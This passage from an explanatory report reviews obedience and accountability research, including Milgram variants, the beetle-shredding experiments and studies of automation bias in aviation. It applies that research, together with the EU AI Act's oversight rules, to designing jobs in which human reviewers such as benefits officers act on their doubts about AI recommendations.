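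Four of the 40 examiners (10%) refused to press all ten switches, compared with 9 of the 40 teachers (22.5%). This difference was not statistically significant, and researchers would need about 135 people in each group to detect one of that size reliably. Grzyb and Dolinski still think it is probably real, because the teachers' odds of refusing were 2.6 times the examiners'. But the plausible range for that ratio is 0.7 to 9.3, which includes 1, meaning no effect. Their Bayesian analysis of the refusals favoured no effect by about seven to one, though they describe that result as not fully conclusive.

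The difference is clearer in the experimenter's prompts. He had to urge teachers to continue significantly more often than examiners. The median number of prompts for teachers was 0.5, so exactly 20 of the 40 needed at least one, while fewer than half of the examiners needed any. Nine of those 20 teachers eventually refused, so the other 11 hesitated and then pressed every switch.

The number of prompts partly duplicates the number of refusals, because nobody could end the session without first resisting all four prompts. Grzyb and Dolinski add that in Milgram's full-length sessions, people who needed prompting were the most likely to quit later, so some of the 11 might have refused at a higher voltage. That is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish that teaching made people refuse, although it supports the claim that teaching made them more reluctant. If reviewers reacted the same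 way, a more involving job would give them more doubts, and they would still approve some of the outputs they doubted.

The experiment is also weak evidence about job titles, because participants in both groups drew the role of "teacher". The groups differed in what they had done, and one had also spent more time with the learner. Grzyb and Dolinski doubt that the extra time mattered, because people in earlier studies who filled in questionnaires alongside the learner were no less obedient. But they accept that a proper test would need another group who first did something unrelated with the learner, such as a jigsaw puzzle.

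The teachers also had information the examiners lacked. They had just watched the learner get every pair right, so they had reason to think he knew the answers and that the shocks weren't helping. Similarly, an officer who gathers the evidence on a claim will know more about it than one who only checks the result, regardless of how responsible either feels.

### Passing on an order

Other experiments have changed who carries out the harmful act. When another teacher pressed the switches, nearly all of Milgram's participants kept going. In *The Perils of Obedience*, Milgram writes that they excused themselves by saying the man at the switch was responsible. He thought this arrangement was dangerously typical, because people find it easy to ignore their responsibility when they are only an intermediate link in a chain.

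Kilham and Mann (1974) ran a version of Milgram's obedience experiment in Australia that separated "transmitters", who passed on the order to give a shock, from "executants", who gave the shock. Blass reports that 10 of the 25 male executants and 4 of the 25 female ones obeyed fully. This overall rate of 28% was the lowest that Blass found for any standard version of the experiment. Caspar, Ioumpa and colleagues (2022) write in *Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary* that earlier experiments found more obedience among intermediaries than among people who carried out the act themselves.

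However, the executants in Kilham and Mann's study believed their orders came from another volunteer. They may have obeyed less partly because a peer gave the order, and not only because they had to press the switch themselves.

The 2022 study by Caspar and colleagues compared intermediaries with commanders. Participants lay in a brain scanner and sent orders to someone who could give another participant real, mildly painful shocks. They decided whether to order each shock when they were commanders and passed on the experimenter's decision when they were intermediaries. They earned five cents for every shock in either role.

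As commanders, free to choose, the 38 people in the analysis ordered a shock in about 24 of 60 trials (41%). When they were intermediaries, the experimenter told them to order a shock in 30 of 60 trials, and they did so about 25 times on average (82%). The total number of shocks was almost the same in both roles, so the intermediaries did no more harm overall than they had chosen to do as commanders. The 82% is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that people will pass on an order they wouldn't give.

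The roles made a bigger difference to how people felt. Participants rated their responsibility at 81% when they commanded a human and 56% when they were intermediaries. In a second experiment, judgements of time, the indirect measure of the sense of agency, did not differ between the two roles. Intermediaries could still refuse. Of the 40 people originally recruited, 10 said they deliberately withheld some of the shocks the experimenter ordered.

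A benefits officer who sees the job as passing the software's verdict to the payments system may feel like an intermediary. Calling the officer a commander might restore some of the lost responsibility, but an earlier experiment suggests that people with the power to decide are not necessarily kinder. In *Only giving orders* (Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard, 2018), women took turns as commander, agent and victim. The 35 women analysed chose shocks in 31.6 of 60 trials on average when someone else had to give the shocks and in 29.2 when they gave them themselves, a small difference that was only just statistically significant.

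The women felt 82% responsible as commanders, 89% as agents who chose freely, and 41% as agents under orders. The first two figures did not differ significantly, so the women felt about as responsible for ordering a shock as for choosing to give one. But their judgements of time suggested a weaker sense of agency when they gave orders than when they chose and pressed the key themselves.

A person in charge of others can also be following someone else's instructions. Blass describes a 1982 experiment by Shelton, who asked 24 people to read a detailed summary of Milgram's research and then play the experimenter in a similar study. They knew the learner was acting but didn't know the teacher was too. As the shocks increased, the teacher grew angry and close to tears, complained of stomach pains and begged to stop. Even so, 22 of the 24 ordered the teacher to continue to 450 volts.

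These people had just read about the danger of obedience and had the authority to end the session, yet they kept doing the job Shelton had given them. A "decision owner" whose managers plainly expect confirmations could be in a similar position.

### "The decision is yours"

The best evidence for a title like "decision owner" comes from *Conflict experience and resolution underlying obedience to authority* (Götz, Mitschke and Eder, 2023). The researchers told participants that the study was about what destruction feels like. Participants used a coffee grinder to shred coffee beans and then, in the first experiment, a paper crane. The experimenter next handed them seven live flour beetles in test tubes and told them to shred the beetles one at a time. A hidden compartment in the grinder kept the beetles safe, and no participant in the second experiment reported suspecting this when asked.

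Some participants received only the instructions. If they objected, the experimenter said, "Follow my instructions. I am responsible." If they objected again, he explained the study's purpose and said it was necessary to proceed. Other participants received nearly the same instructions and prompts, but the experimenter added that the choice was theirs. Their first prompt was "I want to emphasize: I am responsible. The decision is yours."

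| Experiment | What participants had to shred | Complied when instructed | Complied when reminded that they could choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Coffee beans | 23 of 23 | 22 of 22 |
| First | Paper crane | 23 of 23 | 21 of 22 |
| First | Live beetles | 22 of 23 | 7 of 22 |
| Second | Coffee beans | 31 of 31 | 30 of 30 |
| Second | Live beetles | 22 of 31 | 11 of 30 |
| Second | Dead beetles | 30 of 31 | 25 of 30 |

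Across the two experiments, 81% of people told to shred the live beetles did so, compared with 35% of those told they could choose. The groups were small, but the effect was large and appeared both times.

After the reminder, people mostly refused when they had an objection, and nearly all of them still shredded the beans and the crane. An employer would want reviewers to be selective in the same way.

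In the first experiment, 17 of the 22 people who heard the reminder objected to killing the beetles, and 15 of them held out through both prompts. Only 4 of the 23 people without the reminder objected, and 3 of those gave in. Because assignment was random, the second group probably liked killing beetles no more than the first. Many of them must have complied without objecting but would have refused if the experimenter had given them the reminder. Comparing the groups puts that share at about 64% in the first experiment and 34% in the second. An agency could use the same method to estimate how often its officers approve flags against their own judgement, without relying on what they say about their doubts.

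Everyone in the study already had the right to refuse, because the experimenter had told them beforehand that they could leave at any point without giving a reason. Reviewers are in a similar position, since their authority to reject an output may be set out in a policy they read on their first day. If reviewers are like Götz's participants, the wording they see when they decide could change what they do even though their formal powers stay the same.

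The reminder worked even though the experimenter claimed responsibility in the first prompt to both groups. The groups differed in who had the choice. Those who complied still felt highly responsible for killing the beetles. Many chose the top of the scale, and ratings did not differ significantly between the groups. Götz and colleagues think this counts against Milgram's theory of the agentic state.

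Caspar's participants, by contrast, felt much less responsible when they followed orders. The results may conflict because each of Caspar's participants experienced both situations and could compare them, whereas each of Götz's experienced only one. Götz also compared 22 people who complied when instructed with 11 who complied after the reminder, too few to rule out a moderate difference.

The beetle experiments differ from AI review because they involve a question of values rather than fact. Few people would think the experimenter knew better than they did whether it is wrong to kill a beetle, but software that flags a claimant for fraud may well use information the officer doesn't have. Reminding officers that the decision is theirs should help those who are sure of an error but feel obliged to confirm the flag, but not those who can't tell whether they or the software are right.

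### What might the three job descriptions do?

"Confirm the output" states the answer the employer expects, so it is the closest of the three to the instructions in the beetle experiments. It also describes a narrow task. Like the examiners in Poland, the officer arrives when the work is finished and only checks the result.

Rewording the description may do little, though, if the software's recommendation still appears at the top of the screen. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) compared people who saw an AI's recommendation with people who received help in weighing hypotheses but no recommendation. Recommendations did not make people better at telling one kind of case from another, but they changed how much evidence people required before giving a particular answer. Participants who knew more about the task were better at telling cases apart, but their knowledge did not affect how much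 evidence they required.

Overall performance was the same with and without recommendations, so an employer who looked only at accuracy would have missed the change in how people decided. The experiment varied what people saw and did while their job description stayed the same, which suggests that the design of a task can change how people decide.

A doctor giving a second opinion normally examines the patient afresh. If the agency wants the same from the officer, it has to let the officer study the claim before seeing the flag. The officer would then know more about the case and have an independent view to defend. If the officer sees the flag first, calling the review a "second opinion" doesn't change the work. The phrase might even make an officer feel less responsible, because it implies that others will also have a say.

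The title "decision owner" has the most support because it conveys the same message as the reminder that more than halved compliance in the beetle experiments. But participants saw that reminder at the moment of choice, and reviewers may stop noticing a title that appears on every screen. A title also doesn't address the effects of AI on attention and confidence that Ji describes, and "decision owner" would be misleading if the officer had only one usable option, as some of the drone overseers did in the study by Faas and colleagues.

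"Owner" can also mean the person who answers for the result. The beetle experiments don't support using the title to transfer blame, since the experimenter kept the responsibility and handed over only the choice. An officer who hears "this is your decision" as "this will be your fault" might become more careful, or might stick to the software's recommendation for self-protection.

### Experiments with labels in AI-assisted work

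Researchers studying AI-assisted work have mostly tested labels for the AI rather than for the reviewer. *Designing Human-AI Systems* gave an AI that recommended job candidates a human-like, robot-like or generic identity and described it in positive, negative or neutral terms. Participants then made hiring decisions, and the researchers measured how often they agreed with the AI. The participants' own role was the same throughout.

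*Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) came closer to changing how people saw their own part in the work. In this field experiment with 388 employees of the clothing retailer Gap, some learned to treat Microsoft's AI assistant Copilot as a "thought partner" while others received ordinary technical training. But the first group had also used a structured method for working with the AI in pairs earlier that day, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the phrase. It measured document quality and changes in participants' beliefs, but not whether participants rejected bad outputs.

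Calling an AI a partner might invite discussion, or it might make disagreement feel disloyal. The bank scenarios by Nyilasy and colleagues can't show which effect occurs, because all of them described a team.

An agency could separate the title from the task by dividing caseworkers at random into four groups with the same files, software and powers.

| Title | Sees the flag first | Records own view first |
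|---|---|---|
| "Output checker" | Group 1 | Group 2 |
| "Decision owner" | Group 3 | Group 4 |

If the title matters, groups 3 and 4 should override more wrong flags than groups 1 and 2. If the order of work matters, groups 2 and 4 should override more of them than groups 1 and 3. The files would also need to include plenty of correct flags, because the title "decision owner" might lead some caseworkers to reject correct flags to prove their independence.

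## Does holding reviewers accountable make them object?

An agency that calls the benefits officer the "decision owner" may also make the officer answer for the decisions. It could ask for written reasons, audit a sample of files, or have the officer defend a stopped payment at an appeal. These are accountability cues, signals that reviewers will have to justify what they decide or bear the consequences. Such cues could make reviewers object to bad recommendations more or less often, depending on what reviewers must answer for and to whom.

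### Answering for what, and to whom?

Under outcome accountability, the agency judges the officer by results. If the officer rejects a flag and the claimant turns out to be committing fraud, that counts against the officer, however sensible the decision looked at the time. Under process accountability, the agency judges how the officer reached the decision, such as whether they compared the dates of the two addresses and gave a reason that fits the file. An officer who did this has done the job properly, even if the decision turns out to be wrong. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) is a handbook chapter on the distinction.

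The audience matters too. Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed the research on how accountability affects judgement and found that it can weaken a bias, strengthen it or make no difference. They concluded that people think hardest and most self-critically when they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to answer to an audience that meets these conditions:

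- They don't know what the audience thinks.
- The audience wants an accurate answer.
- It cares more about how they reached the answer than about a particular result.
- It is reasonably well informed.
- It has a legitimate reason to ask.

An earlier experiment helps explain why the audience's views matter so much. *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability* (Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger, 1989) tested three predictions about how people respond to being held accountable, and the results supported all three. If people know the audience's views and have not committed themselves, they save effort by adopting a position the audience will accept. If they don't know its views, they consider several sides of the question, because an objection could come from any of them. If they have already committed themselves, they spend their effort defending what they said.

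An officer whose manager pushed for the fraud software knows which answer will please the manager, and can give it without thinking much about the file. The officer would have to think harder if they had to explain the decision to an outside auditor who had never expressed an opinion of the software. But if the auditor asks for an explanation only after the officer has confirmed the flag, the officer will probably look for reasons to justify that decision.

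In an interview with Beck (2017), Tetlock said that most forms of accountability don't improve judgement, and that the useful ones have to be designed carefully. People must respect the audience, be unsure of its views, and feel no pressure to justify what they have already said or done. Few workplaces meet these conditions by accident, since employees usually have a good idea of what their manager wants.

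Experienced professionals also adjust to their audience. *Do the Right Thing* describes a simulated meeting about advertising copy among real staff from several agencies. It reports that accountability could lead them to emphasise whatever was acceptable to the people they felt accountable to, rather than the most accurate information. A review by Hall (2015) lists other harmful effects of accountability from earlier research, including more age stereotyping, wasted resources and flawed performance evaluations.

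Most of this research concerns how people form and express judgements, so it doesn't show how many of them privately disagreed with what they said. People who agree with the person they answer to may be complying only in public, or they may also come to accept the view privately. An officer who confirms a flag to please a manager may go on doubting it, or may be convinced by writing out reasons for it.

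### Legal liability in Utrecht

People who know what an authority wants may still refuse if they have to answer for the harm. In the original Utrecht experiment by Meeus and Raaijmakers, more than 90% of participants obeyed orders to disrupt a job applicant's test. In a follow-up published in 1987 and reviewed in their 1995 article, the two researchers made participants legally liable for any harm to the applicant, and only a minority carried out all the orders.

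This is some of the best evidence that accountability can make people act on an objection they already have. Participants in the original experiment had called the orders unfair while carrying them out, so participants in the follow-up would probably have recognized that something was wrong even without being held liable. Liability gave them a reason to refuse. Hearing that they could face a legal claim may also have led them to conclude that the harm was more serious than they had thought.

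The drop in obedience fits two of the explanations for approval despite doubt. Participants may have refused in order to protect themselves, which is also why a reviewer might approve a flag. Or liability may have made it harder for them to see the harm as the experimenter's responsibility. The experiment can't separate these explanations because the same announcement made obeying riskier for participants and placed the responsibility on them.

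Also, participants risked a legal claim only if they obeyed, while refusing meant at worst disappointing a researcher. The benefits officer can get into trouble either way, because a rejected flag might have been correct. To reproduce the Utrecht experiment, an agency would therefore have to make officers liable for wrongly stopping payments, not for mistakes in general. It should then expect them to reject some correct flags as well.

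### Accountability in the cockpit

The first experiments on accountability and automated advice were part of aviation research in the 1990s. *Automation*, a report to NASA by the psychologist Linda Skitka, describes the task her research group used. Eighty students each completed eight simulated flights, in which they kept a moving target centred with a joystick, reported their position at certain points on a map and pressed a button whenever a gauge went into the red. Half of them also had an automated monitor that announced these events and recommended what to do. The researchers told these students that the monitor could be wrong but the other instruments were always right.

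On six occasions, the monitor recommended something that the instruments contradicted. Students followed it 3.92 times on average, or about 65% of the time, and only one student never did. They underestimated its accuracy, guessing that about 82% of its recommendations were correct when 94% were. But the joystick task needed constant attention, so many of them may have followed the monitor without looking at the gauges.

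In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested whether accountability would reduce the errors people make when using an automated monitor. They compared students held accountable for different aspects of their performance with students who were not accountable. Students accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors, both when the monitor gave bad advice and when it missed something. Accountability for other aspects of the work did not have the same effect.

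An agency could easily hold officers accountable for the wrong aspect of their work. Officers who answer only for how many cases they clear have no extra reason to check an address.

The 2000 experiment provides less evidence about approval despite doubt than its results might suggest. When the monitor missed an event, it made no recommendation, so students who caught the event were paying attention rather than objecting. Skitka and colleagues attributed the students' acceptance of bad advice partly to overlooking the other instruments and partly to believing that the automated aid had better judgement. Neither explanation involves students approving advice they doubted. Accountability seems to have helped mainly by making students check the other instruments.

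In *Automation Bias*, a flight simulator study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, telling professional pilots that they were accountable made no significant difference to their performance. But pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance and their use of the automation made fewer errors than the rest. *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) also found less automation bias among people who saw themselves as accountable.

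The pilots' sense of accountability is weaker evidence than the students' results because it was not randomly assigned. Conscientious pilots may both feel accountable and check their instruments, without either causing the other. The null result may have occurred because an airline pilot already answers for the lives of everyone on board, so a researcher's announcement adds little. If so, accountability cues should have the largest effect on reviewers who currently answer to nobody.

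Another experiment gives some support to the student findings. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets in simulated combat with help from an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Those with the less accurate aid made more identification errors, but this difference disappeared among students who were held accountable. This suggests that accountable students followed the less accurate aid less readily. However, the difference could also have disappeared because students with the more accurate aid made more errors, so this result alone doesn't prove that accountability helped.

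### What do newer experiments test?

Recent experiments with AI have often varied rewards or statements of responsibility without making participants explain their decisions to anyone. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) argues that people rely too much on AI partly because the usual experiment gives them little incentive to do otherwise. Changing the incentives significantly reduced over-reliance and improved the performance of people working with the AI. This result shows that consequences matter, but it doesn't show whether having to explain a decision to another person also matters, because a bonus doesn't require that.

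*Trust, Accountability, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice* (Dharanikota and Ilango, 2026), a registered trial, comes closer to testing this. Participants forecast demand for products, see an AI's forecast and can then revise their own. Some learn that they are responsible for the AI's errors, and others learn that an outside analytics team is. A second experiment will separately test three parts of accountability: who takes the blame, whether anyone monitors performance, and whether users can challenge the AI. About 400 participants are planned for each experiment. The trial is due to run until December 2027, and its registry entry contains no results.

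Those parts are worth separating because an employer can change one without the others. An officer might take the blame for the software's mistakes without any way to challenge them, or work under constant monitoring while someone else takes the blame.

In the first experiment, though, the outside team is responsible for monitoring and correcting the AI, so participants who hear about the team also have a reason to think the forecasts are more accurate. If they rely more on the AI, it may be because they feel less accountable or because they reasonably trust a forecast that somebody has checked. A cleaner comparison would tell both groups about the team and change only who is accountable for the remaining errors.

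The main measure will be the weight participants give to the AI's forecast. A participant who fully adopts the forecast but still thinks it is wrong would score 1, the same as a participant the AI has convinced.

*Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis* applies a similar idea to medicine. Participants assessed written cases in four groups. Three groups received a statement dividing responsibility between clinicians and the AI's developers, and the fourth was a control. Participants gave a first diagnosis, received advice and a rationale from OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and then gave a final diagnosis. This order lets researchers see when someone abandons a correct diagnosis. It also gives every participant an opinion to defend, which may make them less willing to follow bad advice than clinicians who see the AI's answer first.

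Some reviewers have no doubts to voice, so accountability would first have to make them doubt the recommendation. An officer who already suspects a certain kind of claimant won't question a flag that confirms the suspicion, even if the officer is willing to object. In *Can accountability moderate decision-makers' biased processing of AI algorithmic advice?*, Busuioc and Alon-Barkat build on their earlier finding that people in the Netherlands tended to follow algorithmic advice selectively, when it matched their stereotypes. They designed a new experiment that randomly assigns some participants to expect, before deciding, that they will have to justify their decisions.

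*How Context Shapes Teachers' Use of AI Grading* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2025), a registered trial, will not settle whether accountability makes reviewers object either, because its survey is anonymous and none of the teachers has to answer to anyone. The plan was for about 1,500 teachers to mark short pieces of work with no AI suggestion, with a suggested mark, or with a suggested mark and an explanation. The registry entry lists no results yet, and when they appear they will concern explanations.

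### Answering to the claimant or to the manager

Together, the Utrecht result and the research on audiences suggest that reviewers should object more often to recommendations they doubt when they must answer for the person affected, and less often when they must answer to a manager who tracks departures from the AI. An agency could truthfully describe either arrangement as holding its officers to account.

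The earlier blame formula shows how large the difference could be. In that example, the officer had to be 79% sure of an error before overriding the AI. The table changes the invented penalties behind that figure to represent the two audiences.

| Accountability | What changes | How sure the officer must be |
|---|---|---|
| As before | Nothing | 79% |
| Claimants can demand an explanation | Blame for a wrongly stopped payment rises from 4 to 12 | 50% |
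| A manager counts every override | Cost of any override rises from 1 to 3 | 93% |
| Both | Both | 59% |

An officer who is 70% sure that the flag is wrong would reject it if the claimant were the only one who could demand an explanation, but would confirm it if the manager were the only one counting. The software and the officer's opinion of it are the same in both cases.

Both sides have reasonable evidence, but no study compares them directly. The Utrecht follow-up supports the first, although its participants faced legal liability and had no manager. Evidence from Poland supports the second, since employment advisers almost never changed the algorithm's category in a service where some managers discouraged it. Jurors can also discourage disagreement, since mock jurors in the radiology experiments were harder on radiologists who disagreed with the AI. In the Penn State research, they were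 more lenient when they learned how often the AI made mistakes, so the risk of disagreeing may depend on what the audience knows about the AI.

Reviewers also have to guess what their audience thinks of the AI. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla point out in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions* that people who try to anticipate a third party's preferences can make worse decisions. A manager might count overrides only to find faults in the software, but officers who see the count without knowing its purpose could assume that a low number is good.

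Making officers answer to the claimant has a drawback that follows from Lerner and Tetlock's conditions. Officers can guess a claimant's wishes as easily as a manager's, since nearly everyone wants their payments to continue. An officer who expects to face the claimant can therefore reject the flag without studying it. That would protect the claimant whose addresses were updated late, but also someone who invented an address. So a test of accountability needs correct flags as well as wrong ones.

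### Do accountable reviewers notice more or object more?

Accountability can change how many errors reviewers notice, how often they act on the ones they notice, or both. The number of wrong outputs they override depends on both, so it can stay the same if one rises and the other falls.

Suppose, as in the earlier example about responsibility, that officers doubt 40 of 100 wrong flags, override 30 and approve the other 10. The agency then asks for written reasons on every case and starts counting overrides. Writing reasons makes officers read more carefully, so they doubt 60 of the next 100 wrong flags. But the count makes them nervous, and they override only 30 of those 60. The agency's log shows the same number of overrides as before, although officers now approve 30 wrong flags they doubt, up from 10.

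A null result like the one with pilots could in principle hide something similar. There is no sign that it does, and the pilots' existing sense of responsibility is a simpler explanation, but data on errors alone couldn't distinguish the two possibilities.

Researchers could separate the effects by varying when reviewers learn they are accountable. Three groups would study the same case files, privately record whether they think each flag is wrong, and then close the file and decide. The first group would never be told that they must justify their decisions. The second would learn this before opening the file, and the third only after recording their view.

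If the second group recorded more correct doubts than the first, accountability made them notice more. The third group could not have noticed more, because they had finished with the file before they learned they would be held accountable. If the third group overrode a larger share of the flags they doubted than the first group did, accountability made them more willing to act. Recording a view might itself make people stick to it, as it did for Deutsch and Gerard's students, but everyone in the experiment would have recorded one, so this would not explain a difference between the groups.

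The third group could also test the two-sided prediction. Half the reviewers in this group would learn that the claimant can ask them to explain a stopped payment, and the other half would learn that a manager will see how often they override the software. If the prediction is right, the first half should override more of the flags they doubt than the second half, even though neither has learned anything new about the case.

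## How should an oversight job be designed so that doubts are acted on?

An agency that wants its officers to act on their doubts has to know what stops them, because the right fix depends on the obstacle. A clearer screen won't help an officer who is afraid of a supervisor. A kinder supervisor might reduce that fear, but won't help if the officer never opened the file.

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, name four conditions that a person must meet to oversee an AI system effectively:

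- Causal power: the person can change what the system does or what follows from it.
- Epistemic access: the person knows enough to recognise a risk and to see what would reduce it.
- Self-control: the person can choose any available course of action and carry it through, which someone exhausted or numbed by boredom may be unable to do.
- Fitting intentions: the person wants to reduce the risk.

On their account, a person with causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible person with fitting intentions.

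An officer who confirms a flag despite doubting it has already spotted the mistake and has the power to reject the flag. Unless tiredness has weakened their self-control, the officer lacks a fitting intention, because at that moment they want to avoid trouble more than they want to protect the claimant.

Employers influence whether overseers intend to correct the AI's mistakes. Sterz and colleagues suggest that overseers who must file a report on every override may leave a wrong output alone if they think they couldn't explain the change well. They also describe a recruiter who has to guard against unfair AI rankings while inviting only the best candidates to interview. The recruiter can't do both if the only way to correct an unfair ranking is to invite people who look weaker on paper. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on workshops and research into job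 design, adds that satisfying work could make overseers more likely to intend to do the job properly, though designers can't rule out overseers with conflicting interests.

### What does the AI Act require?

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act deals with power and knowledge much more than with intentions. Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, with the aim of preventing or minimising risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

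- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for malfunctions
- stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or halt the system safely with a stop button or something similar.

Sterz and colleagues note that little in the text corresponds directly to fitting intentions. A warning about over-reliance doesn't help an officer who already distrusts a flag but fears the consequences of rejecting it.

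No organisation has to comply with Article 14 yet, because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed it. Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems whose purpose the Act lists as high-risk, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk systems covered by EU product-safety law. Systems already in use by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A benefits agency with high-risk software already in place could therefore have until 2030 to comply.

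### Should reviewers judge the case first?

Asking officers for their own view before they see the AI's flag should reduce anchoring and give them a position to defend. In Deutsch and Gerard's experiment, students made far fewer errors when they wrote down their own judgement first, but results with AI are less encouraging.

In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (2024), Agudo, Liberal and colleagues asked 150 people from Spain to rate defendants' probability of guilt as high, medium or low. Each person read three cases, each with seven witness statements that all pointed the same way. A fictitious AI gave the right verdict in the first two cases and the wrong one in the third. About half the participants saw the AI's verdict, confirmed or changed it, and then gave their own judgement on a separate screen. The rest gave their own judgement first, then saw the AI's verdict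 and confirmed or changed it. The table shows the results for the case the AI got wrong.

| Response | Judged first | Saw the AI first |
|---|---|---|
| Own judgement was correct | 49 of 74 (66%) | 28 of 76 (37%) |
| Gave the correct verdict when confirming or changing the AI's | 32 of 74 (43%) | 26 of 76 (34%) |
| Kept the AI's wrong verdict at that step | 10 of 74 (14%) | 15 of 76 (20%) |

The large gap in the top row compares people who hadn't yet seen the wrong advice with people who had, so it shows that wrong advice does harm but not that judging first protects anyone from it. Once both groups had seen the advice, the difference in accuracy was no longer statistically significant. At least 17 of the 49 people who began with the correct verdict gave it up on the next screen.

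Few of them switched to the AI's answer. By subtraction, 32 of the 74 people who judged first ended on "medium". They may have become unsure, or they may have wanted to avoid contradicting the AI outright. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

A second experiment, with 260 Spanish speakers and nine cases, gave much the same result. The AI was wrong in three cases. Of the people who judged each case before seeing the AI's verdict, 31% got all three right in their final answer, compared with 30% of those who saw the verdict first. Judging first helped in some earlier work. In a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, which Agudo and colleagues review, people looked for the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a dish, and followed wrong AI advice less if they had answered first.

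*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested people on harder material. In its first study, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions about contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They gave an answer and a confidence rating, questioned a language model they knew was usually right, and then answered again. The model answered three of each person's four questions correctly.

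Participants' accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but they would have reached 75% by adopting the model's answer every time. Because everyone recorded a first answer, the study can't show how much that helped. It does show that a recorded answer is a weak defence against the model's influence when people have little basis for it, and these participants began only slightly better than chance. They also seem to have been persuaded, since the probability they gave to the model's answer rose from about 53% to 81%. The benefits officer who has seen the same address mismatch before has a firmer view of the case.

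Before questioning the model, half the participants also read its arguments for both answers. This made no significant difference to their overall accuracy, but they did better on the questions that the model got wrong. Recchia and colleagues hadn't planned that comparison, so it needs repeating. If the result is confirmed, an agency might do better to show officers a case against each flag than to give them an empty box for their first impression. However, the participants who read the arguments gave less accurate final probabilities on average.

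Judging first takes time on every claim, including the many that the software gets right. It also records the officer's initial view, so when an officer writes "probably a late address update" and then confirms the flag, the agency has rare evidence that the officer may have approved it despite doubt. If managers use these records against officers, officers will learn to write whatever they expect the software to conclude.

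### How can an agency make it easier to object?

Under the earlier blame formula, the officer had to be 79% sure of an error before overriding, partly because an override took extra effort. If the agency dropped the override form, or required an equally long explanation for every approval, the threshold would fall to 10/14, or 71%. The remaining gap between 50% and 71% comes from unequal blame, which changing the paperwork wouldn't remove.

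Officials in Catalonia use an algorithm called RisCanvi to estimate the risk that a prisoner will reoffend. According to Agudo and colleagues, a different person must validate any change to the algorithm's estimate, and officials disagree with the algorithm only 3.2% of the time. In the first guilt experiment, five sixths of participants rejected the AI's wrong verdict, although confirming it took fewer clicks. The two cases are only loosely comparable, because the participants faced an obvious error and the officials usually didn't, but they suggest that needing a colleague's permission discourages disagreement more than a few extra clicks do.

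Making it as easy to override a recommendation as to approve it will also produce some careless overrides. If officers must give reasons for every approval, those with forty cases waiting will soon paste the same sentence into each one.

An officer who is 60% sure a flag is wrong might prefer an option between confirming and rejecting it. The agency could add a button marked "I doubt this", which sends the case and a short reason to someone with time to check. This would suit officers who fear overruling the software. It would also expose faults that could stay hidden if officers quietly put off the case.

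The first guilt experiment came closest to testing such a button, with its "medium" option. When the AI was wrong, 67 of the 150 participants ended up choosing "medium", including some who had earlier given the correct verdict. A doubt button might likewise attract officers who would otherwise have rejected the flag.

In the earlier example with 100 wrong recommendations, reviewers overrode 50 and approved 8 that they still doubted. Suppose that reviewers use the button for all 8 of those cases and also for 10 of the 50 they would have overridden. If the people who check the doubts reject half of these 18 recommendations, the agency corrects 4 errors it would have missed and misses 5 it would have corrected. The button increases the number of errors corrected only if the checkers reject more than about 56% of the 18.

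The agency also has to decide whether payments continue while an officer's doubt is being reviewed. If they stop, the claimant still can't pay the rent, even though the officer has recorded an objection.

### Does a second reviewer help?

People find it easier to refuse when they aren't alone, as Milgram's participants did when two peers refused. But a second officer who sees that a colleague has confirmed the flag may just confirm it too, and each may rely on the other to catch mistakes. The agency can prevent this by hiding the first officer's verdict until the second has decided.

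If two officers each miss 40% of wrong flags, and their misses are independent, they both miss only 16%. If the same misleading document fools them both every time, they still miss 40%, and the agency pays for a second review that catches nothing more. The real figure will usually fall between the two.

A second officer who receives only flagged claims knows what the software concluded, even if the first officer's verdict is hidden. Recchia and colleagues warn that evaluators who know or can guess an AI's conclusion may favour it before they apply any method of checking it. To hide the software's conclusion, the agency would have to mix in unflagged claims, which would make an expensive procedure more expensive. Many agencies could afford this only for a random sample of claims or for decisions that are hard to undo.

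Agudo and colleagues propose a different order, in which a person decides first, the AI gives a second opinion, and an outside auditor or committee settles any disagreement. They did not test it. The officer would reach a view before seeing the AI's, but the agency would lose much of the speed it bought the software for.

### Can test cases keep reviewers alert?

Officers who rarely meet an error tend to stop looking for one. Sterz and colleagues note that this is partly rational, because a reliable system frees people to attend to other things. But after a long run without bad consequences, this inattention can become what earlier researchers called "learned carelessness". Training that exposes people to a system's errors can help them recognise such errors later, although Sterz and colleagues acknowledge that attempts to improve oversight through training have had mixed results.

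An agency could also slip invented claims with known errors into officers' ordinary work. This would keep officers checking for errors. It might also help those who already have doubts, because an officer who is praised for rejecting a planted error has some evidence that the agency means what it says about overrides.

Someone has to write convincing fake claims and keep them out of the payment system. Officers may learn to recognise the fakes, and the agency can plant only the kinds of error it already knows about. If it plants too many errors, officers will overestimate how often the software is wrong and start rejecting correct flags. So the tests need to include correct flags too, and officers should know roughly how common errors are in real claims.

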